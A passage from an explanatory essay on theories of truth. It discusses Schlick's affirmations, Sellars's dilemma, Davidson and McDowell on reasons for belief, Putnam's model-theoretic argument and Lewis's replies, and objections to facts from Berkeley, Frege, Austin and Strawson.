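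Schlick went well beyond the claim that origin matters. He held that knowledge makes contact with reality in what he called *Konstatierungen*, or affirmations, such as "Here now blue". The words "here" and "now" mean something only when they accompany a gesture towards something present. So a person can understand an affirmation only by comparing it with the fact, and grasps its meaning and its truth together. Schlick concluded that one cannot be mistaken about an affirmation, any more than about a tautology. But an affirmation lasts only as long as the experience. If he writes down that he perceived blue on a certain day in April 1934, the result is a protocol sentence, which is a hypothesis like any other. He admitted that nobody can build on affirmations. They come at the end of a test, as when an astronomer looks through the telescope and finds the star on the cross-wire where the theory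 predicted it.

Affirmations give a peculiar kind of support, because by the time anyone can use one as a premise, something uncertain has taken its place. The argument for their certainty is also weak. Even if I have to attend to a patch of colour to understand "Here now blue", I can still call a greenish patch blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick*, Neurath dismissed the idea of affirmations as metaphysics, and Carnap wanted to know how to translate them into the language of physics.

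Schlick also rejected Neurath's view that one's own protocols have no special standing. He wrote that if all his books and teachers agreed with one another but contradicted much of what he observed, he would keep his own observations and exclaim "What I see, I see!" Colour-blind people, however, often sensibly trust other people over their own observations about whether two things differ in colour. But they have to hear or read what others say, so the correction still reaches them through their own senses.

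Carl Hempel took Neurath's side. According to Milkov's *Carl Hempel* (2013), the philosopher Susan Stebbing invited Hempel in January 1935 to lecture in London on the exchange, and the lecture became his paper "On the Logical Positivists' Theory of Truth". Hempel describes how the Circle moved step by step from a correspondence theory taken from Ludwig Wittgenstein to a "restrained coherence theory". He restrains it by appealing to the protocol sentences that scientists actually accept, which is how he would exclude the fairy tale. Bertrand Russell objected in 1940 that the police could then determine empirical truth, since they can influence what people accept.

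Lewis (1991), in *Hidden Agendas*, recounts that Schlick answered by claiming he could check what his guidebook said about the number of spires on a cathedral by standing in front of it, and that his opponents allegedly found a "detestable metaphysics" in this. They could reply that Schlick compares the guidebook's sentence only with the judgment he forms on counting the spires, but David's criticism of Kant's argument applies to this reply too.

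However, Schlick had described verification in much the same way in his earlier work. There, as Lewis explains, a prediction is verified when it is identical with a judgment someone makes on observing. For example, Leverrier predicted from the disturbed orbit of Uranus that a new planet would be found in a certain place. Galle looked through a telescope and judged that it was there, and the two judgments matched. So both sides could accept that checking the guidebook involves two judgments, but they disagreed about why the one made in front of the cathedral should carry more weight than the sentence in the book. Schlick took the judgment made there to be true because it expressed what he was experiencing. Lewis asks what entitled him to do so, when verification was supposed to be the way to establish that a judgment matches the facts.

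### Sellars's dilemma

Wilfrid Sellars's essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) is the main source of an argument that no experience could give a judgment this sort of authority. The argument matters because of a regress of justification. Someone may believe tomorrow is Wednesday because they believe today is Tuesday, and that belief may rest on others. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* explains, the chain must go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop at beliefs whose justification does not come from other beliefs. Foundationalists think it stops, many of them at beliefs that experience justifies directly.

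Sellars's opposition to this is now usually stated as a dilemma, in a form that owes much to Laurence BonJour:

1. An experience either has propositional content, meaning that it presents something as being so, or it does not.
2. If it has no such content, it cannot be a premise for any conclusion, so it cannot be a reason for a belief.
3. If it has such content, it may present things wrongly, so it needs justification itself before it can justify anything.
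4. So in neither case can an experience bring the regress to an end.

Suppose that Jack's experience at the window is just a sensation of grey. A sensation is not a statement, and it no more implies that the shirt is grey than that the light is bad. If the experience instead presents the shirt as grey, Jack can ask whether to trust it, as he can ask whether to trust a friend who tells him the colour.

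Schlick's affirmations run into this difficulty. They are supposed to be too close to experience to need support, yet they are also supposed to say something that a prediction can match. Sellars, who discussed them, added that a report such as "This is green" has authority only if the speaker knows that people who make such reports in such conditions are generally right. On this view, even the simplest observation depends on general knowledge about observers. This requirement is demanding, and it makes it hard to say that small children know the colour of anything.

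Most replies to the dilemma deny one of two assumptions. The first, in step 2, is that a reason has to work like a premise. The second, in step 3, is that anything that can misrepresent the world needs justification.

### Davidson's thesis about reasons

In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), Donald Davidson wrote that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". He accepted that sensations cause many of our beliefs, but he held that explaining what caused a belief does not show why anyone is justified in holding it. Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, points out that, on this view, observation beliefs have no special kind of justification and differ from other beliefs only in what causes them.

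Howard-Snyder, in *On an ‘Unintelligible’ Idea*, reconstructs several arguments for the thesis from Davidson's texts and rejects them all. On the simplest reconstruction, a sensation cannot justify a belief because the relation between them is causal, and a causal explanation of a belief does not justify it. This follows only if causation is the only relation between them, but a sensation can also make the belief it causes likely to be true. Howard-Snyder notes that foundationalists have always required some relation of this kind in addition to causation.

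A more promising argument is that whatever justifies a belief must confirm it, or make it more likely to be true, and that only states with propositional content, such as beliefs, can confirm anything. Sensations have no such content, so they cannot justify beliefs. Howard-Snyder replies that when his wife pinches him, he feels pain and believes that he feels pain. The pain itself, and not merely the proposition that he is in pain, makes this belief extremely likely to be true. Other philosophers think that justification is a matter of fulfilling one's duties as a believer, and on their view justification does not require confirmation at all. A careful person deceived by a demon might neglect no duty, and so be justified, although nothing confirms their beliefs.

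The example of the pinch shows that something without content can make a belief likely to be true, but not that it can be a *reason* for the belief. Suppose a brain tumour caused everyone who had it to believe, out of nowhere, that they had a brain tumour. The tumour would make the belief almost certain to be true, but it would not give anyone a reason to hold it. The obvious difference is that people feel pain and do not feel the tumour. So anyone replying to Davidson in this way must claim that being aware of a pain can support a belief, and Davidson can ask what this awareness is, if it is not already a belief that one is in pain. It is probably something else, since a newborn presumably feels pain without believing anything about it. But the foundationalist must still explain how such awareness becomes a reason for someone who does have beliefs.

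### Experience as taking in facts

John McDowell agrees that a bare sensation could not be a reason, but denies that perceptual experience is one. In *Mind and World* (1994) he argued that experience has conceptual content. When Jack looks at the shirt, his experience already presents it *as* grey, and seeing it this way uses the same concepts as judging that it is grey. In Howard-Snyder's summary of the view, the world consists of facts, which we take in when we experience them and affirm when we believe them. If this is right, Davidson was wrong to treat experience as merely a cause of belief.

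Even if an experience has content, it is not a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line looks longer even to people who have measured both and know they are equal. This also suggests an answer to step 3 of Sellars's dilemma. We ask people to justify what they claim, and someone to whom the lines look unequal has not claimed anything, so the experience can be misleading without being unjustified.

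It is less clear that such an experience supports a belief. A follower of Davidson can say that the look of the lines gives no reason to think them unequal until one accepts it, and accepting it is believing. McDowell would answer that when nothing goes wrong, Jack sees *that* the shirt is grey. The fact is then available to him, whereas in an illusion there only seems to be such a fact. Jack may not be able to tell these situations apart, but that is the general problem of scepticism, which Davidson's account of justification also faces. In 2008 McDowell gave up the claim that experience has propositional content, though he still called its content conceptual, so he has to deny that only something with propositional content can support a belief.

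### Two senses of "reason", and reliable causes

Hannah Ginsborg, in "Reasons for Belief" (2006), argued that McDowell had overlooked an ambiguity in the word "reason". Suppose that Jack thinks it has been raining because the street is wet. We can say that his reason is the fact that the street is wet, which counts in favour of rain. We can also say that his reason is his belief that the street is wet, which makes his conclusion rational from his point of view. Davidson did not need to deny that facts, which are not beliefs, are reasons in the first sense. His thesis concerns reasons in the second sense, the states of mind that make a conclusion rational.

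Jack's having a certain experience can be a reason in the way the wet street is. But the wet street does not make his conclusion rational if he hasn't noticed it, and Ginsborg thinks that an experience falling short of belief doesn't make it rational either. So her distinction defends Davidson against McDowell. It also makes Davidson's thesis less useful to a critic of correspondence, because the street itself still counts as a reason for thinking that it has rained.

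Reliabilists can accept all this and deny that justification always requires a reason. In the version of reliabilism that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs and the believer has no better process available that would have led them to give it up. Good eyesight in daylight is a reliable process of this kind, so the causal link between the shirt and Jack's belief helps to justify the belief, whether or not Jack has ever thought about his eyes. This is an attractive account of how children know what they see.

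BonJour's best-known objection concerns a man called Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence for or against the existence of such powers. He finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most people feel that this belief is irrational, although it comes from a reliable process. Norman is like Kant's unknown witness, who may be honest but gives the court no grounds for relying on him. A reliabilist can reply that Norman ought to have wondered where the belief came from. That seems reasonable, but it requires some of the reflection that reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary.

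Reliabilism fits badly with epistemic accounts of truth because it explains justification in terms of truth. It holds that a belief is justified if it was produced by a process that usually yields true beliefs. Defining truth as a kind of justification would then be circular. So a philosopher who wants to explain truth in epistemic terms needs another account of justification, whether or not Davidson's thesis is correct.

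### Whether the thesis concerns truth

Even if Davidson is right that only beliefs are reasons for beliefs, Jack can explain why he trusts what he sees at the window more than what he thought in the dark. He believes that daylight is good for judging colours and that his eyes have seldom misled him. He therefore knows more about his eyes than the court knows about its witness. But he learned some of this by using his eyes, so the support is circular. Coherentists about justification reply that beliefs can support one another like the bricks of an arch, and that justification belongs primarily to the whole system. The Internet Encyclopedia's entry expresses doubt that this is a complete answer. Even if it is, it is an account of how beliefs are justified, so a correspondence theorist about truth can accept it.

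Davidson treated his thesis as an account of justification rather than truth, and he later regretted the title of his article, which suggests otherwise. Brons explains that for Davidson, coherence justifies the further belief that Jack's belief about the shirt is true, but does not make Jack's belief true. Coherence can justify this further belief only if most of our beliefs are already true, which Davidson argued separately.

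At the same congress in Paris, Carnap insisted on separating the definition of truth from the criterion for confirming a statement. Jeffrey thinks Neurath and Hempel had confused the two. They should also be kept apart because, for most statements, nobody has confirmed either the statement or its negation. If being true were the same as being confirmed, neither would be true. Jeffrey reports that in 1955 Hempel still found it excruciating to recall his papers from the 1930s, and thinks Hempel had been interested in confirmation all along.

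McDowell's deeper complaint concerns how beliefs can be about the world at all. If experience only causes our beliefs and never gives us reasons for them, he thought, our thinking is in danger of "frictionless spinning in a void". This would trouble a correspondence theorist more than any doubt about justification, since a belief that is not about the shirt cannot correspond to a fact about it. Davidson answered that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. This assumes that causes can determine what our thoughts and words refer to.

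## Whether anything fixes which things our words refer to

A belief can correspond to a fact about a certain cat only if something makes it a belief about that cat. Some versions of the correspondence theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on correspondence calls object-based, explicitly rely on reference. They define a judgment as true if its predicate corresponds to the object that its subject term refers to. From the late 1970s Hilary Putnam argued that nothing singles out one relation of reference from the many others that would fit everything we say equally well. If he was right, truth cannot consist in a single match between words and the world, because there is no such match. Davidson suggested that our simplest beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them. This is one possible answer to Putnam, but Putnam rejected answers of that kind.

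### Reshuffling the things we talk about

An interpretation of a language assigns a thing to each name, a set of things to each predicate, and a set of ordered pairs to each relation word such as "is on". Its domain is the collection of everything the speakers talk about. Let h be any one-to-one reshuffling of the domain. This means that h sends each thing to a thing in the domain, never sends two things to the same one, and leaves nothing out. We can then build a second interpretation from the original:

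- Each name refers to h of its old referent.
- Each predicate applies to the h-images of the things it used to apply to.
- Each relation word holds between h(x) and h(y) exactly when it used to hold between x and y.

Every sentence keeps its truth value. Suppose there are only three things: a cat called Tibbles, a mat and a tree. The cat is on the mat, and nothing else is on anything. The cat and the mat are soft, but the tree is not. Let h send the cat to the mat, the mat to the tree and the tree to the cat.

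| Expression | Original interpretation | Reshuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibbles" | the cat | the mat |
| "is soft" | the cat and the mat | the mat and the tree |
| "is on" | the cat to the mat | the mat to the tree |

"Tibbles is soft" is still true, because "is soft" now applies to the mat. "Tibbles is on something" is still true because of the mat and the tree. The mat is not on the tree, but "is on" no longer stands for being on. "Everything is soft" used to be false because of the tree, and now it is false because of the cat. Changing only what "Tibbles" refers to would have made "Tibbles is on something" false, since the mat is not on anything. The changes to "is soft" and "is on" compensate for the change to the name.

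The general proof starts from the fact that, for any predicate P, a thing a is in the set assigned to P if and only if h(a) is in the set of h-images of P's members. This requires h to be one-to-one. If h sent both the cat and the tree to the mat, a name for the tree would refer to the mat, and the false sentence that the tree is soft would become true. The same reasoning covers pairs. Adding "not", "and" or "or" makes no difference, because the truth value of the result depends only on the truth values of the parts. Adding "something" or "everything" makes no difference either, because h leaves nothing out. Three things can be put in six orders, so even this tiny language has six interpretations that agree on every sentence, and ten things can be put in more than three million orders.

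In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam gives an example that answers the objection that a sentence's meaning determines whether it would be true if things were different, as well as whether it is in fact true. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) recounts the example, which reinterprets the nouns in "A cat is on a mat" as "cat\*" and "mat\*". In possible worlds with both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. In worlds with a cat on a mat but no cherry on a tree, the words apply to cats and mats. In worlds with no cat on a mat, they apply to things that are never on one another. So "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat, even though in our world it is about cherries.

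That example deals with one sentence. The book's appendix contains a theorem for whole languages. If at least one predicate applies to some things but not to everything in at least one possible world, then a second interpretation disagrees with the first about what the predicates apply to, yet makes the same sentences true in every possible world. The proof chooses a reshuffling separately for each world. (Identity has to count as part of logic here, since every reshuffling leaves it as it was.)

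None of this yet threatens the truth of anything we say, since "Tibbles is soft" is true on all six interpretations. One could accept that no fact settles which interpretation is correct. Abbott and Hauser think W. V. Quine accepted this, whereas Putnam found it unacceptable and blamed the realist for it. But accepting it raises a problem about inference. *The Price of Inscrutability* extends the reshuffling argument to interpretations on which words change their reference from one moment to the next. Suppose someone reasons that Tibbles is on the mat, that whatever is on the mat is asleep, and that Tibbles is therefore asleep. If "Tibbles" might refer to the cat in the first premise and to the tree in the conclusion, it is hard to see why anyone should trust the inference.

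### An ideal theory that could not be false

Putnam's other argument, in *Models and Reality* (1980), does concern truth values. It starts from a puzzle that the logician Thoralf Skolem raised in 1922. Georg Cantor had proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, in the sense that no pairing gives each real number a whole number of its own. Standard set theory includes this theorem. But by a result of Leopold Löwenheim and Skolem, if the theory is true on any interpretation, it is also true on one whose domain has no more members than there are whole numbers. There is no contradiction, because the pairing exists but is not in the domain, so the sentence denying that there is one comes out true on that interpretation. But the axioms of set theory evidently don't determine what "set" means.

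Putnam argues that adding the rest of science, with every measurement anyone could make, would not determine what our words refer to either. He imagines extraterrestrials with an advanced mathematics who reject the axiom of choice, which most of our mathematicians accept. He thinks it would be wrong to say that they had simply made a mistake, because each group's axioms are true on the interpretations that fit its own theory.

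He then applies the same reasoning to physical objects. Imagine an ideal scientific theory that is consistent, has every virtue scientists look for, and agrees with every possible observation. A realist about truth believes that even this theory might be false. Putnam's argument against the realist can be set out as follows:

1. Because the theory is consistent, some interpretation makes it true. This follows from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem.
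2. In that interpretation, we can replace whatever stands in for each observable thing with the thing itself. The theory is right about observable things, so words such as "red" and "touches" will then apply to them correctly.
3. The resulting interpretation fits everything we could observe and everything we want from a theory.
4. Nothing beyond this could make an interpretation the intended one.
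5. So the intended interpretations are the ones that fit in this way. The theory is true on all of them, which means that it is true.

Suppose the theory describes an unobservable particle that does not exist. The realist will say the theory is false. But if the world contains enough other things, we can take the particle's name to refer to some of them and reinterpret the other theoretical terms to match. Putnam concludes that the claim that an ideal theory might be false "seems to collapse into unintelligibility".

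In this version of the argument, "cat" still applies to cats because cats are observable. Putnam then supposes that an interpretation has to fit only our sensations. On that assumption, what "cat" and "dog" refer to is no more fixed than what the particle's name refers to.

The mathematics is fairly secure. Tim Button, who examined it in detail, defends Putnam against most of the technical objections. But it matters less than Putnam's presentation suggests. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis points out that the argument needs only a fairly trivial fact: almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, as long as the theory is consistent and the world has enough things in it. He adds that nothing in the proof depends on the theory's being ideal. If we added undetectable gremlins to present-day physics, the resulting theory would be true on the same grounds, provided that physics made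 no false predictions. This is awkward for Putnam, who wanted to connect truth with *good* theories. Lewis suggests on his behalf that the meaning of our present words might depend on the theory we would eventually arrive at.

The whole argument therefore depends on step 4, as an example from Bas van Fraassen (1997), in an article also called *Putnam's Paradox*, shows. In the example, the only non-logical word in a language is "water", and the axioms of a theory in that language imply that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. If the universe contains only finitely many water molecules, and so only finitely many samples of water, the theory is false on any interpretation on which "water" refers to water. Putnam can maintain that the theory is true only by insisting that nothing makes "water" refer to water.

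### Causes and "just more theory"

The obvious reply to step 4 is that causation connects words with things. People use the name "Tibbles" because of their dealings with a cat, and neither the mat nor the tree played the same part. Putnam had himself helped to create the causal theory of reference. He and Saul Kripke had argued that a speaker can refer to something without being able to describe it, because the speaker's use of the word goes back through other speakers to an occasion when someone named the thing. As Putnam notes, this explains how reference passes from one speaker to another but assumes that the first speaker could already single the thing out. Gareth Evans made the more ambitious proposal that a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs in which it occurs. For many of us, the dominant source of our beliefs about electrons is a textbook, so Evans had to add conditions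 on which causal chains count.

Putnam's rejoinder would apply even if someone found the right conditions. He says that putting a causal theory of reference into our total theory is "just adding more theory", which we can reinterpret along with everything else. For example, we might add the sentence "'Tibbles' refers to whatever causes people to use it". A reshuffling that moves the name from the cat to the mat will also make "causes" stand for some other relation, which the mat bears to whatever takes the place of people's uses of the name. The added sentence is true on both interpretations, so it cannot help us choose between them. It could help only if "causes" were "already glued to one definite relation with metaphysical glue".

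Lewis, following Michael Devitt, answers that Putnam misunderstands the causal theorist's proposal. The causal theorist requires an interpretation to *conform* to the causal constraint, but Putnam treats the proposal as requiring only that an interpretation make a statement of the constraint true. The reshuffled interpretation makes the statement true by changing what "causes" means. But the constraint applies whether or not anyone states it, and however people interpret the statement. The reshuffled interpretation doesn't conform to it, because the mat is not what causes people to say "Tibbles".

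Putnam can still ask what gives the words of this reply their meaning. If the causal theorist repeats the causal account, Putnam will say that this begs the question, and if the theorist offers a different account, Putnam can ask the same about the words in that account. Lewis admits that the theorist cannot win such an exchange. But he compares it to arguing with a sceptic who doubts the law of non-contradiction, and says that the rules of debate sometimes favour the side that is wrong. The causal account might still be true, and the words used to state it might refer in just the way it describes.

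Putnam's deeper reason for this move is that "the world does not pick models or interpret languages" and we must do it ourselves. If reference depended only on what we stipulate, any constraint on it would have to be something we say or think, and so would be more theory. Lewis replies that referring is not just something we do. This seems right, because people referred to water before they had any views about reference, and the views they later formed were probably wrong.

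Putnam's own solution also makes it harder for him to resist this reply. He thinks the puzzle arises because the realist first describes how we use a language and then asks what could give it an interpretation. On his view, understanding a language means knowing how to verify its sentences, so our use of "cat" already fixes what it refers to, and we can rule out the interpretation that exchanges cats and dogs because we don't intend "cat" to refer to dogs. In the same period he explained truth through ideal justification, as part of an "internal realism" that, Brons reports, he gave up in the early 1990s. But "verify" and "use" are words too. If someone proposed to reinterpret them, Putnam would presumably answer that our actual practice of verifying matters, not a description of it. The causal theorist says the same about causation. Our use of "cat" includes looking at cats, feeding them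 and calling them, so it is hard to see why a practice can fix reference but its causal connections with cats can't.

This doesn't show that any causal theory is correct. A defender of Putnam can say that he was asking why one physical relation, among so many, should count as *reference*, and causal theorists have not produced an account that covers every word. Numbers, for instance, do not seem to cause anything. But that is a much more ordinary difficulty than the one Putnam claimed to have found. Panu Raatikainen reports that philosophers have discussed the model-theoretic argument widely and generally found it unconvincing.

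Putnam later redirected his model-theoretic argument against indirect realism, the view that we perceive things only by way of something in our own minds. Steven Reynolds, in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*, thinks this target makes better sense of what Putnam had said about causal theories. He also thinks a causal theorist might take the argument as a reason to hold that we perceive things such as cats directly. A causal theorist who agreed would be close to McDowell's view of experience.

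### Natural properties

Lewis did not himself rely on causation to stop the reshuffling. He thought that causal theories often work but that descriptions sometimes matter more, and he preferred to treat causes as part of the description that speakers associate with a word. Since a description really is more theory, he needed a different constraint, and he took one that G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist, had suggested to realists.

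Lewis holds that things resemble and differ from one another whatever we think about them. Gold things have something in common that the members of a miscellaneous class, such as the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, lack. Most of the classes that a reshuffling assigns to our predicates are miscellaneous, and Lewis thinks this makes them less eligible to be what a word means. The most eligible properties are the fundamental ones that physics tries to discover, such as mass and charge. Others are more eligible the more briefly one could define them in terms of these. Being a cat would take a long definition, but a randomly chosen class of objects would take a far longer one. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making what we say true and giving our words eligible referents. A theory that is ideal by our standards can then be false, because the interpretations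 that would make it true may give its words referents that are not eligible enough.

In the case of the three objects, naturalness counts against the compensating changes. "Is on" has to stand for a relation that the mat bears to the tree because the cat is on the mat, and nobody could define that relation without using h. Naturalness doesn't directly prevent "Tibbles" from naming the mat, since a mat is a perfectly good object to name.

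This suggests that naturalness alone does not always fix reference. Suppose everything in the universe had an exact twin, arranged in the same way on the far side of space. A reshuffling that swaps each thing with its twin would leave every natural property and relation unchanged, so naturalness gives no reason to think that "Tibbles" refers to the nearby cat and not to her twin. But people who use the name mean the cat they have met. A realist will probably want causal connections to help fix reference too, either as a separate constraint or, as Lewis preferred, as part of the descriptions.

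Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Brons quotes him as saying in 1983 that the idea that nature determines what our words stand for is "totally unintelligible". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, so anyone who takes physics at face value already accepts some such distinction. He answered the objection that "eligible" is also open to reinterpretation in the same way as he had answered the one about causes. The referents have to *be* eligible, and it is not enough for a theory of eligibility to come out true.

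It is less clear why being natural should make a property more likely to be what someone means. Suppose a child has learned the word "cat" from a dozen examples. Each was a cat, and therefore also either a cat or a stone on the far side of the Moon, but we have no doubt that the child means cats. Lewis can say that cats form the more natural class. But we might equally say that human minds group things this way, and that creatures with different minds might have learned something else. That would also rule out the strange interpretation, without assuming that some classes are more natural than others independently of us. Lewis would reject this explanation if it meant that our theorising creates the divisions, since any theory is open to reinterpretation. But the child's disposition to group cats together is not a theory, and it could constrain what the word refers to, just as causation can.

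Lewis accepts that naturalness would leave some questions of reference unsettled. Quine had asked whether a foreign word that seems to mean "rabbit" might instead apply to rabbit parts still attached to rabbits, and Lewis concedes that these parts are hardly less eligible to be referred to than rabbits are. A realist can accept this indeterminacy because it is much less radical than indeterminacy between cats and cherries.

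Lewis adds that even if Putnam's argument had succeeded, most of the realist's picture would have survived. There would still be a world that we did not invent, with parts that belong to many different classes. But our words would have too many good interpretations, which would make truth too easy to achieve. Traditional opponents of realism had complained of the opposite, that we could not reach the world at all.

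### Whether coherence theories are any safer

If the objection did succeed against correspondence, it might favour a theory that explains truth by relations among beliefs, depending on what has to cohere. On the simplest view, the truthbearers are sentences and coherence is consistency. Reshuffling what words refer to does not affect consistency. "Tibbles is soft" contradicts "Tibbles is not soft" whatever the name refers to, and Neurath's machine could ring its bell at a contradiction without anyone having settled whether Otto's protocol is about a table.

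Putnam's argument needs "not" and "all" to have definite meanings. Lewis, crediting Robert Farrell, observes that Putnam was not entitled to exempt logical words from the argument. If only our total theory fixes what words mean, it has to fix the meanings of logical words too, and then it is no longer settled which sentences contradict each other.

Most coherence theorists require beliefs to support or explain one another as well as to be consistent. Whether one belief supports or explains another depends on what they are about. A cat having slept on the mat helps to explain the hairs there, but a cherry having been on a tree doesn't. Someone could reinterpret "explains" so that the sentence claiming an explanation stayed true, but the coherence theorist requires the beliefs to actually explain one another, whatever the word is reinterpreted to mean. This is again Lewis's distinction between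 conforming to a constraint and making a statement of that constraint true. Coherence theorists who need this distinction can't object when correspondence theorists use it too.

The objection looks different if the truthbearers are propositions. The proposition that the cat is on the mat is about cats whatever anyone's words refer to, so changing what the words refer to does not affect its correspondence with the fact. The uncertainty is instead about which proposition Jack expresses when he speaks, or believes when he looks at the mat. Lewis thinks that starting with thoughts instead of words would only move the problem. A coherence theorist faces it too, because nobody can tell whether Jack's belief fits with the rest of a system without knowing what he believes.

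The demand for determinate content therefore gives little reason to prefer coherence to correspondence. A correspondence theorist who can meet it still has more to explain, since we can know what "cat", "mat" and "on" refer to without knowing whether the whole sentence corresponds to a further thing, a fact.

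## Objections to facts and to the correspondence relation

Even if something settles what "cat", "mat" and "on" refer to, the fact definition of truth also needs a fact and a relation of correspondence between that fact and the belief. Critics have found both obscure. Some say that a belief is too unlike anything outside the mind to correspond to it, and others say that facts do not exist independently of the sentences we use to state them.

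### Berkeley's likeness principle

In 1710 George Berkeley objected to the view that our ideas represent material things by resembling them. He held that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea", and asked how a colour could be like something invisible, or hardness like something nobody could touch. If truth requires that kind of resemblance, the belief that the cat is on the mat has nothing outside the mind to match, since a belief doesn't have the physical properties of a cat or a mat.

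The usual reply is that a belief resembles a fact in structure. A musical score makes no sound, but it matches a performance because notes higher on the stave are higher in pitch and notes further to the right come later. Similarly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on correspondence explains, a belief and a fact may both be complexes with corresponding parts in corresponding places. In the belief that the cat is on the mat, the concept of the cat has the same place as the cat has in the fact, and the same goes for the mat and the relation of being on.

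Correspondence requires more than shared structure. A kettle on a stove has the same structure as a cat on a mat, namely two things and a relation. The belief that the cat is on the mat corresponds to the fact about the cat because the belief's parts are *about* the cat, the mat and being on. Structure adds only the order of the parts, which distinguishes Othello's loving Desdemona from Desdemona's loving Othello. This answers Berkeley, because a concept or a name need not resemble what it stands for. But it makes correspondence depend on reference, along with any problems reference has. The encyclopedia's entry concludes that correspondence is neither more nor less mysterious than reference. To be consistent, a critic who rejects correspondence as too mysterious should also doubt that words are about anything.

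Another objection is that correspondence would have to reach across space and time, perhaps faster than light. The belief that Charles I died on the scaffold, for example, is supposed to correspond to an event in 1649. But a relation can hold between two things without anything travelling between them. A woman becomes a widow the moment her husband dies, however far away he is. If reference depends on causal chains, those chains run through witnesses and books at ordinary speeds.

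### Frege's circle

In his 1918 essay "Thought", Gottlob Frege argued that nobody could define truth. If truth were correspondence with reality, then to decide whether an idea is true, we would have to ask whether it is *true* that the idea corresponds with reality. That is another question about truth, so "the game could begin again".

Frege's objection works only if it shows that we would have to do an endless series of things, because an endless series of truths would do no harm. If it is true that the cat is on the mat, then it is true that this is true, and so on, but nobody has to work through that series before looking at the mat.

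In *Frege's Choice*, Kim (2021) finds such a series in Frege's conception of judgement. Frege thought that to judge is to acknowledge the truth of a thought (his word for a proposition). Kim's reconstruction, applied to the cat, runs roughly as follows.

1. To judge that the cat is on the mat is to acknowledge the truth of the proposition that it is.
2. If truth is a property of propositions, acknowledging the truth of this one consists in judging that it has that property.
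3. That is a judgement about a further proposition, the proposition that the first one is true. So it consists in acknowledging the truth of the further proposition.
4. Acknowledging that consists in yet another judgement, and so on without end.

If each act consists in the next, we never reach anything that the original judgement consists in. This regress is vicious because nobody could then judge anything.

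Frege himself avoids this problem because he thought that "It is true that the cat is on the mat" expresses the same thought as "The cat is on the mat", so someone who accepts the longer sentence makes no further judgement. Johnston (2021), in *Frege, the self-consciousness of judgement, and the indefinability of truth*, points out that a correspondence theorist cannot say this, because "The thought that Jack is tall corresponds to reality" is about a thought and "Jack is tall" is not. In Johnston's version of the problem, holding something to be true is part of judging it rather than a step before it, but the correspondence theorist would still have to say that anyone who judges one thing thereby judges infinitely many different things.

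Both versions depend on the premise that judging something includes judging that it is true. Kim describes a different account from Peter Hanks, on which judging that the cat is on the mat is simply attributing being on the mat to the cat. A small child can do that without having the concept of truth. Kim thinks Frege's argument forces a choice between Frege's conception of judgement and the common belief that truth is a property, and Frege gave up the common belief. Anyone who doesn't already share his conception has little reason to do the same. Johnston finds the argument compelling, but expects correspondence theorists to reject that conception and knows of none whom the argument has impressed.

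Someone who accepts Frege's conception can still object that even if truth is correspondence, judging that something is true need not be judging that it corresponds to reality. Judging that a glass contains water, for example, need not be judging that it contains H2O. Johnston replies that a person who judges aims at truth, and that nobody can aim at something without knowing what it would be to achieve it. That seems right about a chess player aiming at checkmate. But truth may be more like health, which people aimed at long before anyone could say what it consists in.

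Frege's argument would not help a rival theory, because he applied it to every definition of truth. If truth were coherence, we would still have to ask whether it is true that a belief coheres with the rest. On Kim's reading, the regress would begin even if truth were an indefinable property.

### Austin and Strawson

The best-known dispute about facts was between J. L. Austin and P. F. Strawson at a symposium in 1950. Austin defended a correspondence theory that does not require true statements to resemble the world in structure. He thought philosophers who look for such a resemblance read the features of language into the world.

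Austin relied on two kinds of convention. Suppose Jack says "The cat is on the mat" in his kitchen on Tuesday evening. Demonstrative conventions connect his statement with the particular situation in the kitchen at that time. Descriptive conventions connect the sentence with a *type* of situation, one in which a cat is on a mat. Jack's statement is true when the particular situation is of that type. English speakers could have adopted any other words for this purpose, so the words need not resemble what they describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin*, Austin did not claim that this formula gives a necessary condition for truth, and the messy dispute that followed made his paper harder to understand.

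One difficulty is that a language cannot have a separate convention for every statement, because there are too many statements and people understand sentences they have never met before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on correspondence concludes that the meanings of the words must systematically determine when the whole statement is true. Austin could accept this without supposing that the situation in the kitchen divides into parts as the sentence does, but he would then have to explain how the words combine.

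Strawson objected to treating facts as things in the world to which true statements correspond. When Jack says that the cat is on the mat, he refers to the cat and describes it. His statement is true if the description fits, and Strawson saw no need for a further item to which the whole statement corresponds. The fact that the cat is on the mat is what Jack's statement *states*, when it is true, and not something the statement is *about*. Unlike the cat or the mat, a fact isn't an object that Jack can trip over or wear out. If we ask which fact makes the statement true, the answer just repeats the statement with "the fact that" in front of it, so it is no surprise that true statements and facts always match. Quine later made a similar complaint, that facts are "projected from true sentences for the sake of correspondence".

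In "Unfair to Facts", a 1954 lecture, Austin answered that we do call some things in the world facts. He said the collapse of the Germans was both an event and a fact. A follower of Strawson can reply that this only means it is a fact *that* the Germans collapsed. The collapse took time and happened in certain places, and it would be odd to say either of the fact that they collapsed. Strawson seems to have been right about the word "fact", but Austin's theory needs only the situation in the kitchen, which has a place and a time. Other philosophers use events, or particular instances of properties such as this cat's softness, because these are more like ordinary things than facts are.

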